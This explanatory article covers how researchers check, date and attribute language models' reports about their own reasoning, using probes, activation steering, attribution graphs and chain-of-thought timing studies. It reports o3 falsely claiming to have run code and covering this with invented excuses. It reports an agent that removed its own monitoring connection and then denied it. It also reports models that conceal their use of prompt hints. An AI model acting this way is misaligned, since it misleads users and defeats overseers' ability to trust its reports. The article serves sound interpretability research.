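# Dating and attributing an AI system's reports about its own reasoning when they are partly accurate

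## What it means to check, date and attribute a model's report

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to hold conversations, answer questions and carry out tasks. Users often ask a model how it reached an answer, what it was thinking or what it meant to say, and it replies in fluent first-person sentences. A self-report is a model's statement about its own computation, intentions, thoughts or past actions. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record and alter the numbers that make up its computation, so researchers can compare a self-report with what happened while the model produced its answer. They often find mixed reports, in which some claims match the computation and others do not.

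### A report with three claims

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin", and the user asks how it got that answer. The model writes: "I worked out that Dallas is in Texas. I am a transformer-based language model, so I produced the answer one token at a time. Then I went through the fifty state capitals until I found the right one."

The report is invented, but researchers have found a step like its first one in a real model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completed a sentence about the same capital. They found an internal representation of Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they swapped it for a representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento".

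In the invented case, we can assume that researchers know everything that happened inside the model. The claim about Texas is true and grounded, because the model would have written a different sentence if another internal state had replaced the one representing Texas. The claim about being a transformer is also true, but the model learned it from text during training and would have written it however it had found the capital. The claim about the fifty capitals is false because no such search took place. It is a confabulation, meaning a plausible claim about oneself that is not grounded in the state it describes.

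A user can't tell from the wording which of these sentences are accurate. A verdict on the whole report, such as "mostly accurate", would not help much, because the user needs to know which sentences to rely on. Each claim therefore has to be checked separately.

### What a transformer keeps from earlier computation

The possible sources of a true claim depend on how a transformer, the design behind current language models, produces text. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

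At each token position, the computation passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the connection between layers the residual stream. The stream is a vector, or long list of numbers, that starts from the token. Each layer adds its result to the vector, and later layers can read that result unless another layer deletes it. The vector at one layer and one position is an activation. Researchers usually mean one or more activations when they refer to a model's internal state.

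Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the query as the information a token needs, the key as what it offers and the value as the content it contributes. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head compares the query at position i with the key at each earlier position j to get a weight A_ij. It then computes the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j A_ij v_j, and writes the result into the residual stream at position i.

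The software stores the keys and values of all past tokens to avoid computing them again. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) explains that the states at a position do not change when later tokens arrive, and that the stored keys and values together form an exact internal state of the system. Some trace of the Texas state is therefore still in storage when the model writes its report. The trace is incomplete because later positions have access only to keys and values. The output of the topmost layer is used only to choose the next token, so that token is all that remains of the final step.

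*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) showed that a later answer can draw on this storage. The researchers altered the activations of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a fixed first exchange, removed the alteration, and then asked the model whether anyone had tampered with its state. The visible text was the same with and without the alteration, so any difference in the answer had to come through the stored keys and values. The answers did differ, but the difference was large only under some prompts.

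Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought consists of ordinary tokens, which the model then takes as input like the rest of the text. When the model later describes how it reached an answer, it can reread its chain of thought, as a person could, without using the activations that produced it.

When a model reports on its reasoning within the same conversation, it can draw on the prompt, everything it has written, the stored activations (keys and values), and its weights, which are the numbers learned in training. In a new conversation, it has only the new prompt and its weights.

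### Dating a claim on three scales

Dating a claim means saying when the state it describes existed. The finest scale is the layer within a single pass through the model. In the Qwen experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues altered layers 21 to 42 of 64. They then used the logit lens, which translates the activations at each layer into probabilities over words, to look for the answer "yes". It emerged at about layer 48, peaked around layers 58 to 62, and weakened sharply in the last two or three layers. So even within a single pass, the altered state and the model's detection of it had different dates, and an observer who saw only the final output would have missed much of the signal.

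A report can also be dated by position in the text. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for the alternative "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Interfering with those features changed the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break. If a model reported that it had picked the rhyme before starting the line, this evidence would support that timing for this couplet but not for every poem, since the researchers found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined.

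Some states form during training, long before the conversation, and these are dated by training step. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to make choices for fictitious characters according to hidden preferences, but never trained it to describe those preferences. By checkpoint 1000, the model's choices followed the intended preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82), while its descriptions barely matched its choices (0.25). By checkpoint 3000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The preference was therefore largely in place before the model could report it accurately.

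Every self-report also has a second date, when its own content was formed. The claim about Texas, for example, describes an internal state that existed before the model wrote "Austin". The model may have drawn the claim from a stored trace of that internal state, or it may have worked out afresh, when asked, which state Dallas is in. The claim would be true either way, but in the second case it would come from a new computation that happens to agree with the old one.

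*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared models' ratings of their own states with readings of those states before and after the question was asked. Eight open models each went through 100 ten-turn conversations and, at every turn, were asked to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were "right now". The researchers also read the corresponding state directly from the activations, once over the reply before the question and once at the start of the answer. The ratings had little to do with the earlier reading. Among the combinations of model and concept with a clear positive association, the earlier reading explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for the later one.

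Asking the question shifted the reading of the model's state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation that continued normally. A neutral question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much. A user who asks a model how it feels is asking about the conversation so far, but the model's rating mostly reflects a state that arose after the question. The rating is also a poor report of that later state, because ratings followed the readings for other concepts about as closely as the readings for their own.

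### Attributing a claim to a source

Attributing a claim means tracing it to what produced it, which could be an internal state, the model's own visible text, the prompt, or training. A single sentence can fit all four. For example, a model might say "I worked out that Dallas is in Texas" because of a stored trace of its internal state representing Texas. It might equally say this because its answer contains the word "Austin", because the user's question mentions Dallas and a state, or because it learned in training that people who explain such answers usually begin this way.

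Researchers separate these candidates by changing one and holding the others fixed. In the Dallas case, they could replace the model's internal representation of Texas with one of California, keep the written answer as "Austin", and ask for an explanation. If the explanation changed to California, the visible text could not have caused the change. Knowing only that the explanation is accurate would not identify its source.

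The prompt is an easily overlooked source of accurate reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines a test in which researchers computed labels from a model's activations, then asked the model to predict the labels of new sentences from a few examples. Success seemed to show that the model knew about its internal states. But Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained on the input alone, before any layer had processed it, predicted the labels as well as the model did or better. When they used arbitrary labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than it would have by always guessing the most common label. They conclude that the test did not demonstrate privileged access, which is information about a model's internal state that cannot be recovered from its input or visible output.

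Training is a different kind of source because it can supply a complete, ready-made explanation. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain a task by imitating explanations in its training data, while the circuits that perform the task develop separately. The model's explanation therefore need not match how it performs the task.

Psychologists have found a similar problem in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which people gave plausible but wrong accounts of their own reasons. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often draw on shared beliefs about what usually causes a choice, which is why an outsider can guess the same reasons. A model that drew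 on explanations in its training text would be doing something fairly similar.

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) answered that much depends on what researchers ask for and when. People who think aloud during a task can voice what they already have in mind, generally without changing how they do the task. People who report afterwards rely on memory, and may infer an answer when asked about something they never attended to. A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud because the model produces it during the task, while the invented report about Dallas resembles a report given afterwards. The comparison is limited, since a model's written reasoning becomes input to the computation that follows.

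### Lindsey's four criteria

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) combines several of these distinctions in a definition that other researchers have since adopted. A model's description of its internal state counts as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria.

Accuracy requires the description to be correct. The claim about searching through fifty capitals fails here.

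Grounding requires the description to depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Lindsey's example of a failure is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned to in training. Atkinson and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They call a report faithful if it matches behaviour, and speak of introspection only if it also arises from the process it describes. They count a shared cause as evidence, because if one stored preference drives both the choice and the report, the match between them is not a coincidence.

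Internality requires that a model's internal state lead to its report through a path inside the model, not through its written output. Suppose researchers push a model towards a topic until it can hardly write about anything else, and after a few sentences it remarks that it seems obsessed. The remark is accurate and depends on the altered state, but the model could have inferred it from those sentences, as any other reader could.

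The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is harder to establish. The model must internally register something about its state before or while it describes it. Lindsey imagines researchers stimulating neurons that make a model say "love" while they ask what it is thinking about. The model begins with the stock phrase "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it add "love". The answer is correct even though the model has not recognised anything. Asking whether it notices an unexpected thought is a better test, since stimulation that makes it say "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey regards such evidence as indirect and does not claim to have demonstrated the representation itself.

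Singh and colleagues doubt that behaviour can ever demonstrate monitoring in the relevant sense. They note that a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grew unusually large would be reliable without monitoring anything in that sense. This dispute matters more for claims about self-awareness than for dating and attribution, because the rule's output would still have an identifiable cause at an identifiable layer.

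### The tools and what each can show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind uses the dot product of the activation h and a fixed direction v, h · v, as a score. Martorell and Bianchi obtained their readings of happiness and interest this way. A probe can help date a state because researchers can apply it at every layer and position to see where the information appears.

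A probe cannot show that the model uses the information it decodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an experiment on truthful and deceptive answers that split activations into component features and ranked the features by their weight in a probe and, separately, by their effect on the model's choice between "true" and "false". Many features with large weights in the probe had little effect on the choice, although a smaller group influenced both. Because of this limitation, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers then need to test by intervening on the model.

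Concept injection is one such intervention. Researchers record a model's activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", subtract the average over many other words, and use the difference as a vector for the concept. They then add this vector to the model's activations without changing the text. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scales the addition to the size of the original activation, so that h becomes h + α‖h‖v, where α sets the strength. The researchers know what they added, and at which layer and position, so they can compare the report with a known state. A report that changes with the injected concept is evidence of grounding. Lindsey acknowledges that models never encounter such injections in ordinary use and that the vector may carry meanings besides the intended one.

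An injection experiment also needs sham trials, in which researchers ask the same question but change nothing, to measure how often a model reports a change when there was none. Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten positions or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Under one labelling scheme, LLaMA-3.1-8B answered "none" in only 13% of the sham trials. In that setting, a report of a change was very weak evidence that one had occurred.

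Activation patching replaces chosen activations in one run with those from another run of the same prompt. Zou and colleagues patched the outputs of individual attention heads between runs with and without an injection, and found which heads affected the answer. Patching can locate a cause at a particular layer and position, but researchers still have to use the difference between the two runs to infer what the patched activations represent.

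An attribution graph maps which internal features contributed to a particular output, and by how much. Lindsey and colleagues used one to find the step from Dallas to Texas. They built the graph from a substitute model, which has parts that are easier to interpret but only approximates the original. By their estimate, the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of the mechanism. They therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model, as they did when they exchanged Texas for California.

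## Steps described but not taken: a sum and a program run

Lindsey and colleagues collected a real report of the same kind as the invented one about Dallas. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the column method that children learn at school, but the computation the researchers had traced inside the model was different.

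### How the model reached 95

The features in an attribution graph are components of the substitute model, and many respond to a recognisable property of the text. To find out what the addition features respond to, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded how active each feature was at the equals sign. One feature might be active whenever a number is close to 57, another whenever the sum ends in 5.

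In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. Features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. A separate path works out the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeding into a feature for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare this step to looking up a table entry, because the model has memorised the one-digit sums, as many people have.

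An estimate near 92 fits several answers, and a last digit of 5 fits 85, 95 and 105. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92. The model computes the estimate and the last digit in parallel, before it writes the answer.

Experiments on the original model support this account. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the rest of the last-digit path weakened too, but the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, as one would expect if both numbers ended in 9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92, so the exact digits warrant some caution. More importantly, each path largely kept working when the researchers disrupted the other.

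The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. It was active when the model had to predict the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

### The explanation, claim by claim

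The model wrote in its explanation that it had added the ones digits, 6 and 9, to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The arithmetic is correct, so a reader could easily overlook that the explanation is also a claim about what the model did. Even with correct arithmetic, that claim is true only if the model did something like the steps it described.

| Claim in the explanation | What the graph contains | Result |
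|---|---|---|
| It added 6 and 9 to get 15 | A lookup step for a final 6 and a final 9, leading to "the sum ends in 5" | Partial match: the 5 appears, the 15 does not |
| It carried the 1 | No step that passes a 1 from the ones to the tens | No match |
| It added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 | An estimate of the whole sum from the rough sizes of both numbers | No match |
| It did the ones first and the tens afterwards | Two paths that run in parallel | Conflict |
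| The result was 95 | The output "95" | True, but anyone can read it in the conversation |

One could defend the second claim because the estimate accounts for the carry, but the model did not produce the estimate by carrying. The sum of 36 and 59 is in the nineties only because the ones digits add up to more than ten, and an estimate based on the full size of both numbers takes that into account. Carrying, however, means computing something from the ones digits and passing it to the tens. The estimate near 92 remained when the researchers suppressed the last-digit path, so it did not depend on a value from that path.

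The first claim fits the graph best, but it may not be grounded. The question contained both numbers, so the model could have written "6+9=15" without using any trace of the lookup step. Researchers could check this by replacing the lookup feature while keeping "95" as the visible answer, the same kind of swap as in the Dallas case.

The rest of the explanation probably comes from human textbooks and worked examples. The steps that match nothing in the graph are those of the school method, which is how people usually explain such a sum in writing. This fits the view of Lindsey and colleagues that a model learns to explain a task separately from learning to do it. The textbook origin is still an inference, because the graph they describe traces the answer "95" and not the words "carried the 1". A second graph that traced those words could show whether they depended on the question, the visible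 answer or something left over from the addition.

### What the graph leaves out

The absence of a carry from the graph is weaker evidence than the presence of the two paths. The researchers fill the gaps between the substitute model and the original with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. A carry could in principle be hidden in those nodes.

The method also keeps the original model's attention patterns fixed, so the graph can show that information about the final digits affected the answer, but not why the attention heads moved that information. The graph also does not show how the model determines that a problem calls for addition, which is harder to explain for the journal citation than for a plain sum.

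Lindsey and colleagues built a graph for the conversation as well as for the bare prompt "36+59=", and found the same kinds of features in both. This rules out one simple objection, that the model added differently when it was asked in conversation.

### Carries in other models

Later studies traced the computation in other models and found similar parts, but they did not ask the models how they got their answers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examined the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, directly instead of using a substitute model. It found some neurons that track the ones digit of the sum and others that track the tens digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for each digit position in a wide range of models. Intervening on one group changed its own digit and left the others largely unchanged.

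Finding a carry has proved harder. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested for one by swapping activations between pairs of sums. The researchers seemed to find a carry in the middle layers, at the last token of the problem, but they had probably found the tens digit of the answer, because the two always changed together in these pairs.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, suggest that a model can have something like a carry without carrying in the schoolbook sense. They define the "carry potential" of a column as

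Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 36 + 59, the ones digits total 15, so the tens column has Φ = 1.5 and the carry is 1.

Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the columns that produce it. Its final-layer activations formed groups for carries of 0, 1 and 2, but also varied smoothly with Φ, the carry before rounding. A column with Φ = 0.9 lay closer to the next group than one with Φ = 0.1. The researchers propose that the model makes a noisy estimate of Φ and then rounds it, which would explain why its errors are often off by one and cluster where Φ is close to a whole number. If such a model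 wrote "I carried the 1", the 1 would correspond to something real, but the description would leave out the estimate and the rounding.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes that could read carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Dalton then tried to change the carry in pairs of problems where this should alter a single digit of the answer. One method, which learns what part of an activation to swap, produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 pairs for the finished model and in 1.6% for an earlier training stage. Directly patching activations in another 64 pairs never produced it. Dalton notes that the interventions may have targeted the wrong places or the carry may be spread across many parts of the model. Until an intervention works reliably, finding a carry with a probe cannot confirm a model's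 claim that it used the carry.

A carry that the model writes down before the answer, by contrast, becomes input to later computation. When Dalton prevented later tokens from attending to written steps that used a carry, the model's predictions changed more in the later training stages than in the earliest one. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "carried the 1" only after it had answered 95, so those words could not have contributed to the answer.

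### A program that never ran

Claims about actions outside the model can be much easier to check than claims about steps inside it. In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to work out the cosine of 23,423 and claimed to have used a calculator. The graph suggested that it was guessing, though the researchers could not rule out a calculation that their method missed. The model had no access to a calculator, so they could reject that claim without the graph.

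In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce reported finding many claims of this kind in a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it replies. The model had no tool for running code in the lab's tests, but it told users that it had run Python programs. In dozens of conversations, it claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and copied the results into its answer.

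Transluce's staff first noticed the behaviour while talking to o3. They then had other AI models play the user, which brought the total to more than a thousand conversations, and searched the transcripts with an automated analysis tool. Because o3 could not run code in these conversations, any statement that it had done so was false. Many of the conversations were attempts to bring the behaviour out, so the number of false claims is not an estimate of how often users would meet them.

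In one conversation, a user asked for a random 512-bit prime number. The model gave a number and claimed to have tested it. When the user pressed for details, it described the software it claimed to have used and supplied what looked like the program's output, including timings. The user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3. The model accepted this but did not admit that it had never run a program. It said it had miscopied the number and could not recover the original prime because it had already closed the interpreter.

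This report was also partly accurate. The program a model displays can be a valid test for primes, and the model was right to accept that its number was not prime. The false part was its claim to have run the program to get the number. Each new explanation also protected the one before it. The model blamed the wrong number on a copying error, then said nobody could check because the interpreter was closed. An investigator who had only the conversation would have found the story hard to disprove.

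### Why o3 might have claimed it

Transluce proposed several causes, but its evidence does not show how much each contributed. Some apply to language models generally. Models invent facts, and programmers' writing in the training data is full of statements about running code on a laptop. Models also tend to go along with what a user assumes, and a user who asks "What did the program print?" assumes that a program ran.

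Other causes relate more to how developers train reasoning models. If training rewards correct final answers, a model may get no reward for admitting that it cannot do something. Imagining a code tool may even help it reach the right answer, because it then works through what a program would print. The o3 that OpenAI released could use Python, so it is also possible that the model Transluce tested without tools had been trained with them and carried on as if it still had them.

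Transluce found that OpenAI's other reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, also falsely claimed to have used code tools, and that the reasoning models did so more often than models in the GPT series. This suggests a cause in how reasoning models are trained or used, but they differ from the GPT series in several ways at once. A simpler possibility is that some models volunteer more detail about what they did, which gives them more chances to be wrong. In OpenAI's own tests on questions about people, o3 made more claims overall than its predecessor o1, which led to more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones, though these claims were about the world rather than the model's own actions.

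### Reasoning that disappears between turns

The loss of earlier reasoning is the cause that matters most for dating the model's reports. Before each reply, o3 writes a chain of thought that the user does not see in full. When the user sends the next message, the software gives the model the earlier messages and replies but not the earlier reasoning. A user who asks "How did you generate that number?" is therefore asking about text the model can no longer read.

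Stored activations do not make up for the missing reasoning. Software normally reuses stored keys and values only if all the text before them is unchanged. Removing the reasoning changes the text before the earlier reply, so the model has to process that reply again. It has only the reply's wording and whatever a reader could infer from it. Any account the model gives of its reasoning is a reconstruction formed after the question, and if the earlier reply mentions a Python program, the most natural continuation is to describe one.

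The loss of its earlier reasoning explains why o3 could not recall how it had produced the number, but not why it invented an answer. o3 could have replied that it had no record of that reasoning and no way to run code. The loss also cannot explain a false claim in the first reply, when the reasoning was still in the context. To measure how much the loss contributed, researchers could restore the reasoning, ask the same questions and count how many of the false claims remain.

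### Imagined output and real execution

When a program runs, a separate piece of software, the interpreter, carries out its instructions and returns the output. A model can also predict that output without running the program, and for a short program the prediction can be identical to the real output. For example, a model can easily write that a program adding the numbers from 1 to 10 prints 55 when nothing has run.

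The correctness of the output therefore doesn't show whether a model ran the program. A model could run it and then miscopy the result, which is what o3 said it had done.

In an intermediate case, a model works through a program line by line in its chain of thought. This is a real calculation, but no interpreter was involved, so the model could accurately say "I worked through the code" but not "I ran the code". Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini for the result of a program and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They argue that a false claim to have finished such a task could be an honest error or deliberate deception, and that the chain of thought often reveals deception. The chain of thought is the right place to look for a line-by-line calculation, but it is evidence of intent only to the extent that written reasoning reflects what the model computes.

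To settle whether a program ran, investigators need a record that the model did not write. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the "harness", the code around a model that builds its prompts, calls external tools and manages its state. A model can reach an interpreter only through this kind of code, so the record should be kept there. A useful log would include the tools available to the model, the exact code it sent, the time of each call and the output returned.

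With a log of the model's tool calls, investigators can match a reported run to a particular call and compare the output with the model's reply. If the log is complete and contains no call, the model's claim to have run code is false, including any claim that it used a laptop. If there was a call but the numbers differ, the program ran and the model misreported its result. If the numbers agree, the claim about the run is true, but the model may have reached its answer another way, since models sometimes ignore a tool's result.

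The same kind of check works for denials. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a program's connection to a monitoring system and then falsely told the user it had not (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Anyone could test that denial against a record of the changes to the code.

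## Written reasoning and the moment the answer was settled

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added cues to models' prompts, for example by ordering the options in the worked examples so that the right one was always "(A)". The models often followed the cue but gave other reasons for their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length also used hints in the prompt and often didn't mention them in their chain of thought.

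These experiments tested whether a chain of thought mentions the cause of an answer. A chain of thought also implies when the model settled on that answer. If a model compares four options for a page and then writes "so it must be B", a reader will assume that it settled on B near the end. Researchers can check this by stopping the model partway through or by reading its activations as it writes. The timing they find depends heavily on the task, and there is some dispute about what the readings mean.

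### Three ways to date an answer

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways to find out when a model has settled on its answer. They tested two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on four-option multiple-choice questions from two sets. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond is a harder set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each method takes the reasoning up to some point and predicts which option the model will eventually choose, whether or not that option is correct.

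The first method uses a probe to predict R1's choices on MMLU from its activations. A linear probe, which reads one activation at a time, was right 32% of the time, only slightly better than chance. The researchers then used an attention probe, which combines one layer's activations from every position so far and learns how much weight to give each position. It was right 88% of the time, averaged over the whole reasoning. This suggests that R1's activations do not encode its current answer at every token, so a probe has to find the tokens where they do.

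The second method is forced answering. The researchers cut the reasoning off partway through, add a few characters that end it and begin the answer, and read the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D. This needs no training, but the interruption puts the model in an unusual position.

The third method uses only the text. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, serves as the monitor and reads the reasoning so far, then names the option the first model seems to be heading for. It is instructed not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text shows no preference. The monitor therefore dates the answer roughly as a careful human reader would.

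On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the forced answers were much less accurate at the start, and all three methods improved gradually.

One MMLU question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". Right after the prompt, the probe gave option B more than 90%. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues use the term "performative reasoning" for cases like this, where the model keeps writing as if it were undecided even though a probe can already read its final answer with high confidence.

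Another MMLU question, about Python, went differently. The probe first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, but its prediction changed around when R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, where the syntax differs.

These measurements can be explained without pretence, although the word "performative" may suggest it. Boppana and colleagues point out that developers mostly train reasoning models on whether the final answer is right. This training does little to encourage a model to state an answer early or to stop writing once it has one.

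### The performativity measure

To put a number on the difference, the researchers plotted each method's accuracy against progress through the reasoning and compared how steeply the curves rose:

performativity = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

They smoothed the curves, calculated the difference for each 5% of the reasoning, and then averaged the results. They did the same with forced answers in place of the probe.

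| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On MMLU, the probe's curve starts high and has little room to rise, while the monitor's curve rises, so the slopes differ a lot. For R1 on GPQA-Diamond, both curves rise at nearly the same rate, so R1's answer becomes easier to read from both the activations and the text as it writes more.

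The probe was somewhat ahead of R1's text in revealing the answer on these questions too. R1's value of 0.012 doesn't reflect this lead because the measure compares slopes, not heights. The contrast between easy and hard questions is also much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose value on GPQA-Diamond is about half its value on MMLU.

Which questions are easy depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues ran the MMLU questions on smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A larger model probably knows more of the answers already, so it has less to work out.

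When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. The text R1 would have written after that point would have added little to its accuracy.

### Does backtracking mark a change of mind?

Reasoning models often write things like "Wait" or "Actually, that's wrong". A reader would naturally take such a sentence to mark when the model changed its mind. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label three kinds of turning point: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They then separated the R1 responses in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout (215 of 522) from the rest.

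Responses in which the probe was confident throughout contained 0.020 turning points per step, or about one every fifty steps, and the others contained 0.045. Turning points were therefore about twice as common when the model was less certain. This is a weaker result than the one in the paper's abstract, which describes turning points as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction.

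The researchers also checked whether individual turning points occurred within ten steps of a shift in the probe's prediction. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after a shift. They found no such pattern for R1 on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the turning points seemed to come before the shifts. Changing the size of the window changed the results considerably. Frequent backtracking is therefore some evidence that a model was uncertain during a response, but the position of a particular "Wait" is not a reliable guide to when its answer changed.

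### Choices that are readable before the reasoning starts

Some studies looked for the model's answer before it had written any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) trained probes to predict the answer from the last activation before the chain of thought in five small open models. The probes were scored by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one answer above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On two tasks, about anachronisms and social situations, the probes scored at least 0.98 for every model. Scores were lowest on logical deduction, ranging from 0.69 to 0.88, and written reasoning improved the models' accuracy most on that task.

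*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that models encode some answers before they reason. It cites experiments in which researchers pushed activations along the direction a probe had found and flipped the answer in over half of cases.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose whether to call an external tool. They trained linear probes to predict this choice in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two sets of requests. Just before the first reasoning token, the probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets. About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the scores fell, but they recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end more than 80% of the time.

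A high score doesn't by itself show that the model had already chosen. If the prompt lists no suitable tool, a probe could predict the choice by picking up on that mismatch. The researchers therefore intervened on the activations as well. They averaged the activations before reasoning for examples where the model went on to call a tool (μ₊) and for examples where it did not (μ₋), and used the difference to steer the model:

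v = μ₊ − μ₋  and  h′ = h + αv

As in concept injection, α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, Qwen3-4B switched from not calling a tool to calling one in 62 of 100 examples from one set of requests, and made the opposite switch in 49 of 100. GLM-Z1-9B switched in 11% to 79% of examples, depending on the direction and which of the two sets was used. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed the choice.

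In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool adjusted the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it could not play music. With steering, it wrote that the tool only changed the volume but that the user might be asking for the song through it, and then set the volume to 100.

The steered reasoning describes the tool accurately, but the reason it gives for the call is a confabulation, since the model did not make this call without the added vector. Two other language models compared Qwen3-4B's steered and unsteered responses to one set of requests. In 58 cases, steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool and both judges agreed on a label. They labelled 53 of these as containing invented facts, values or user intentions.

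Although the vector came from activations before the reasoning, the researchers added it both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote. The flips therefore show that this direction influences the choice, but not that the influence took effect before the first reasoning token.

### How often the answer changes along the way

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of the reasoning. This gives a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning and Aₙ the answer after all of it. They dated the decision to the last switch:

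t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁

For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last switch.

The 32% is an average over very different tasks. The model's final answer differed from its answer before reasoning in about 1% of tool selections, a third of multiple-choice questions and about three quarters of problems with a numerical answer. "Decide early" therefore describes the tool choices well, but not most of the numerical answers.

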